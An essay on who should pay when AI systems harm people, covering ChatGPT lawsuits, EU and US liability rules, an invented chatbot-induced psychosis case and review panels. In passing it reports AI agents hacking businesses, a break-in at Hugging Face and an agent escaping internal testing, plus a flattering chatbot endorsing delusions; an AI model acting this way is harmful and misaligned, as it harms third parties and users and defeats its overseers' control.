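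In 2021, Oxfam replaced the moratorium with a policy that allows staff to use biometrics if they can justify it and have assessed the risks. Oxfam took about six years to decide on these conditions, while other agencies were still working out theirs as they scanned people.

Waiting was easier for Oxfam than for UNHCR, because Oxfam doesn't have to register millions of refugees or issue their identity papers. As a charity without UN immunity, it also has to obey ordinary data protection law, under which regulators can impose fines. Restraint by one organisation reduces the number of people exposed to an experiment, but others in the same camp may still run it. Oxfam's moratorium bound only Oxfam, so a family that received its help might still have had to let the WFP scan their eyes to get food.

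### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

OpenAI has no immunity, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that dozens of private suits against it are under way. In the best-known suit, the parents of Adam Raine accuse the company of negligence and of selling a defective product. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, partly by using it without a parent's permission, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

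The argument about misuse may succeed in court, but it is hard to reconcile with iterative deployment. OpenAI is in an awkward position if it learns from uses that nobody planned but also cites them as a reason not to answer for the results.

People who never used the chatbot have sued too. The estate of the woman whose paranoid son killed her filed a case against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. Other claims have ended in settlements, which can help the family that sued but set no precedent for later cases. In January 2026, Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters, agreed to settle with the mother of a teenager who had killed himself.

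State and provincial governments have brought a different kind of claim. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, British Columbia followed in September, and eight more American states filed separate suits on 14 October. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that these eight rely on consumer protection law. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how well it tests ChatGPT, which they say has given dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves. They also blame the company for AI agents that hacked into other businesses.

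A state suing over deception usually doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death, which makes the case easier to win. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. A victory may do little for the people harmed, because penalties ordinarily go to the state. Such suits can still produce large sums and better products, as Meta's $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of social media showed in August.

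OpenAI says that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young users are stronger than those of many competitors. It points to parental controls, reminders to take breaks and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, released in August 2026. It also wants rules for the whole industry instead of for one company. Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may concern events before the teenage version came out. If so, that release is a good reason for a court not to order the same change again, but it doesn't help anyone hurt earlier. The advocacy group Common Sense Media has said that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

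The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating as well. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. A year later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate inquiry, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Both inquiries can force companies to explain themselves to officials, but neither compensates users.

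### What Europe's rules cover

The European Union's revised product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product. Anyone injured by a defective product, whether a user or a bystander, can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. If the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove a defect, a court can presume one.

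A later correction doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. This is sensible, because otherwise every improvement would count as admitting a defect. American courts similarly refuse to accept a later repair as proof of negligence. A more troubling rule lets a maker escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although individual countries can restrict this defence. It is most likely to succeed for undiscoverable failures, which developers also cite to justify iterative deployment.

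The rules also leave out models that have not reached the market, so an agent that escapes during internal testing is probably not covered. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, as incidents with AI agents renewed calls for a new law.

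For explanations, the EU relies on its AI Act, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by LawAI, a research institute specialising in AI law, says this duty is valuable because regulators can't act on dangers they don't know about, but warns that its effect depends on how the Act defines an incident. The report goes to the regulator, so the person harmed may still learn nothing.

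### What the American bills would add

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new regulations, according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). But experts doubt whether existing American law covers damage that an AI agent does without being asked to. If an agent commits a break-in that no human intended, and its developer took reasonable care, a court may find nobody liable.

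Several members of Congress have proposed to change this. A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

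The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, uses them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the bill would require incident reports, impose civil penalties and leave states free to pass stronger laws.

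The liability rule would fit the break-in at Hugging Face well. It is a poor fit for a ChatGPT user whose delusions the chatbot encouraged, because a user isn't a third party. It may not help the victim of a scam either, since a model that writes a fraudulent email is doing what the fraudster asked. The bill is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

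None of these American or European measures gives a refugee a way around UN immunity. They also help only people who know that an AI system harmed them. Someone whose partner left after a chatbot called the relationship toxic may never find out that a chatbot was involved.

### One user under five rules

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A company releases an update to its chatbot to a million people. A fault in the update triggers a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000, or 100 people. One of them spends two weeks in hospital and loses her job, at a total cost of $50,000. While ill, she injures her flatmate, who has never used the chatbot. After three weeks the company notices the fault and withdraws the update.

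| Rule | Who pays for the user's losses | What she must prove | Effect on reporting | Effect on useful releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | The company if it was careless, otherwise she does | Carelessness, and that it caused her illness | Written warnings from staff become evidence against the company | Small for a company that tests well |
| Strict liability | The company | That the update caused her illness and, under product liability rules, that it was defective | Announcing a fault invites claims | Can stop releases whose benefits go mostly to others |
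| No-fault fund | Developers, through a levy | A listed illness soon after using the faulty version | Favourable, since nobody has to admit blame | A small and predictable cost |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, out of the developer's premiums | Whatever the liability rule requires | Insurers may forbid admissions | Hard on small developers that can't get cover |
| Review before release | Nobody | Nothing, because the developer must justify the release | Requires disclosure in advance | Delay |

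#### Fault and strict liability

American judges often explain carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *L* is the total loss and *P* is the chance that the precaution would have prevented it. If each of the 100 victims loses $50,000, *L* is $5 million. A test with an even chance of catching the fault would save $2.5 million on average. A company that refused to spend $1 million on the test was careless and must pay. If the test would have cost $4 million, skipping it was reasonable, and the woman bears her own losses.

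Fault liability would suit the April 2025 update, because a test for flattery already existed. But under fault liability, victims get nothing when the failure was impossible to find in advance. They are therefore less likely to be compensated when the developer has a stronger case for learning from deployment.

Strict liability removes that problem and also gives the company a reason to expose fewer people at first. If each user has a 1 in 10,000 risk of a $50,000 loss, each additional user adds $5 to the company's expected liability. Releasing the update to a million people has an expected cost of $5 million, compared with $50,000 for a first trial of 10,000. Under fault liability, a company that had tested properly would owe nothing in either case. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) makes the general point that liability grows with the risk and leaves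 the choice of precautions to the company, which often knows best what would work.

The usual objection to strict liability is that it discourages innovation. LawAI answers that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a system whose benefits exceed its harm should still be worth releasing. But a developer doesn't collect all the benefits. Suppose a free chatbot is worth $50 to each user but earns the company $3. A liability of $5 per user would stop a release that does far more good than harm. So the objection is reasonable for free services, and weaker for a product whose customers could pay $5 more to cover the liability.

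Some people would let contracts settle who pays for harm. A participant in a discussion at Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, proposed limiting or abolishing most liability for developers of foundation models (large, general-purpose models). Another participant replied that this ignores injured people who have no contract with the developer. LawAI likewise says that contracts can allocate losses among the businesses and users who sign them, but not losses to third parties. The flatmate never accepted any terms, and the woman probably accepted them without reading them.

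Strict liability proposals don't always cover cases like hers either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers liable even when they were not at fault and cancel any waiver in their terms of service. But it applies only to harm that reaches 100 deaths, serious injury to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage or major disruption of infrastructure. The bill adds up deaths and injuries over twelve months, so whether one family could use the law might depend on whether 99 others had also lost someone. The 100 illnesses in our invented update would fall far short of these thresholds. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) fits her case better. It would treat the developer as a manufacturer and let courts consider pre-release testing when deciding whether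 a model was defective.

#### Proving the cause

Both kinds of liability require her to show that the update made her ill, and this may be the hardest part. Suppose 200 of the million users would have had a psychotic episode during those three weeks anyway, and the update caused another 100. The chance that it caused any particular one of the 300 illnesses is then one in three. A civil court normally requires more than one in two, so on these statistics alone all 100 victims would lose.

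Her conversations may convince a court if they show the chatbot endorsing a new delusion every night for a week. But the company holds the records, or may have deleted them to protect her privacy.

Liability also gives the company a financial reason to hide a fault. If it says nothing, perhaps 10 of the 100 victims connect their illness with the update and win $50,000 each. If it announces the fault, perhaps 60 do. Silence therefore saves the company $2.5 million. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the fault is discovered anyway and the other 50 of those 60 then claim. The penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $7.5 million before disclosure was cheaper on average. A duty to report incidents therefore needs to carry a substantial fine.

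#### A fund like the one for vaccine injuries

The United States has run a no-fault fund for vaccine injuries since 1988. Lawsuits had been driving manufacturers out of the market, and Congress wanted to protect the vaccine supply while still compensating injured children. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it prevents. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it unless there is evidence of another cause.

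A similar fund could pay the woman without a trial, but its administrators would have to decide what to do about the 200 people who would have become ill anyway. Paying all 300 in full would cost $15 million. Paying each of them a third of their losses would cost $5 million, which matches the harm the update caused, but the 100 people it harmed would still bear two-thirds of their losses. If the company has 100 million later users, paying everyone in full would cost 15 cents per user. Those users benefit from the correction, so it seems fair that they should help compensate the people harmed before it.

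The comparison with vaccines has limits. Governments urge people to be vaccinated partly to protect others, and no one needs to use a chatbot for the sake of public health. Lawsuits aren't driving AI developers out of the market, so there is little reason to give them the protection from suits that vaccine makers received. A flat levy would charge careful and careless developers the same amount. Raising the levy for companies whose products cause more claims would be better, although it would bring back some of the incentive to hide faults.

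Careless companies should still face lawsuits. The fund could pay the victim quickly, then recover the money from the company if an investigation found that the company had ignored a warning. The flatmate should be able to claim too, but the fund would have to be designed to allow this, since one modelled on vaccine compensation would by default cover only the person who used the product.

#### Compulsory insurance

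Insurance ensures that the money is there if a court awards compensation, though it doesn't create a right to compensation. Insurance matters most when the developer is a small company that could go bankrupt. An insurer may also charge less to developers that test carefully, as car insurers do for safe drivers.

However, car accidents mostly happen one at a time, while a single bad update can hurt people in many countries on the same day. An insurer with 20 AI companies as customers could face claims from thousands of people at once, particularly if several of those companies use the same model. In late 2025, some American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Liability policies also commonly forbid customers to admit fault without the insurer's agreement, so a law requiring insurance should explicitly allow companies to warn the public promptly.

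### Seats for the people exposed

Of the five, only review before release might have kept the woman out of hospital. Support for it is growing. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups urged the Senate to require independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, according to Hashim and colleagues.

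The reviewers in these proposals are mostly technical specialists or officials, who may be good at finding faults but aren't the people who would suffer from them. American research ethics offers a useful precedent. When a board reviews federally funded research on prisoners, at least one member must be a prisoner or someone qualified to represent prisoners. Under a similar rule, a panel reviewing a chatbot's personality would include someone who has experienced psychosis, and a panel reviewing a refugee registration system would include a refugee.

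These members would need to join early. Ziosi and colleagues note that the planning stage of risk management determines which stakeholders an organisation involves and how much risk it will accept. By the time a panel sees the results, someone has already chosen what to measure. For example, a reviewer who saw only the finished tests of the April 2025 update would have seen mostly favourable results. Someone who had experienced a delusion might have asked what the chatbot does when a user says it is the only one who understands them.

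A company could choose an agreeable member and then advertise their approval, so a patients' or refugees' organisation should make the choice. Because one member can't outvote ten engineers, the developer should also have to answer the member's objections in writing before release. If an objection concerns a serious danger to the group, the member could be allowed to delay the release for a few weeks while someone tests it. A permanent veto would go too far, because a cautious representative could block an improvement that others in the same group badly need.

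A panel need not cause much delay. It could examine major changes to a model's personality or memory and leave routine repairs alone. In an aid emergency, it might have to meet after registration has started, with the power to change the procedure but not to prevent it. The hardest people to represent are those nobody can identify in advance, such as the future victims of a fraud. A consumer organisation could speak for them, but it would have to guess what they would accept, and they would still need a way to claim compensation afterwards.
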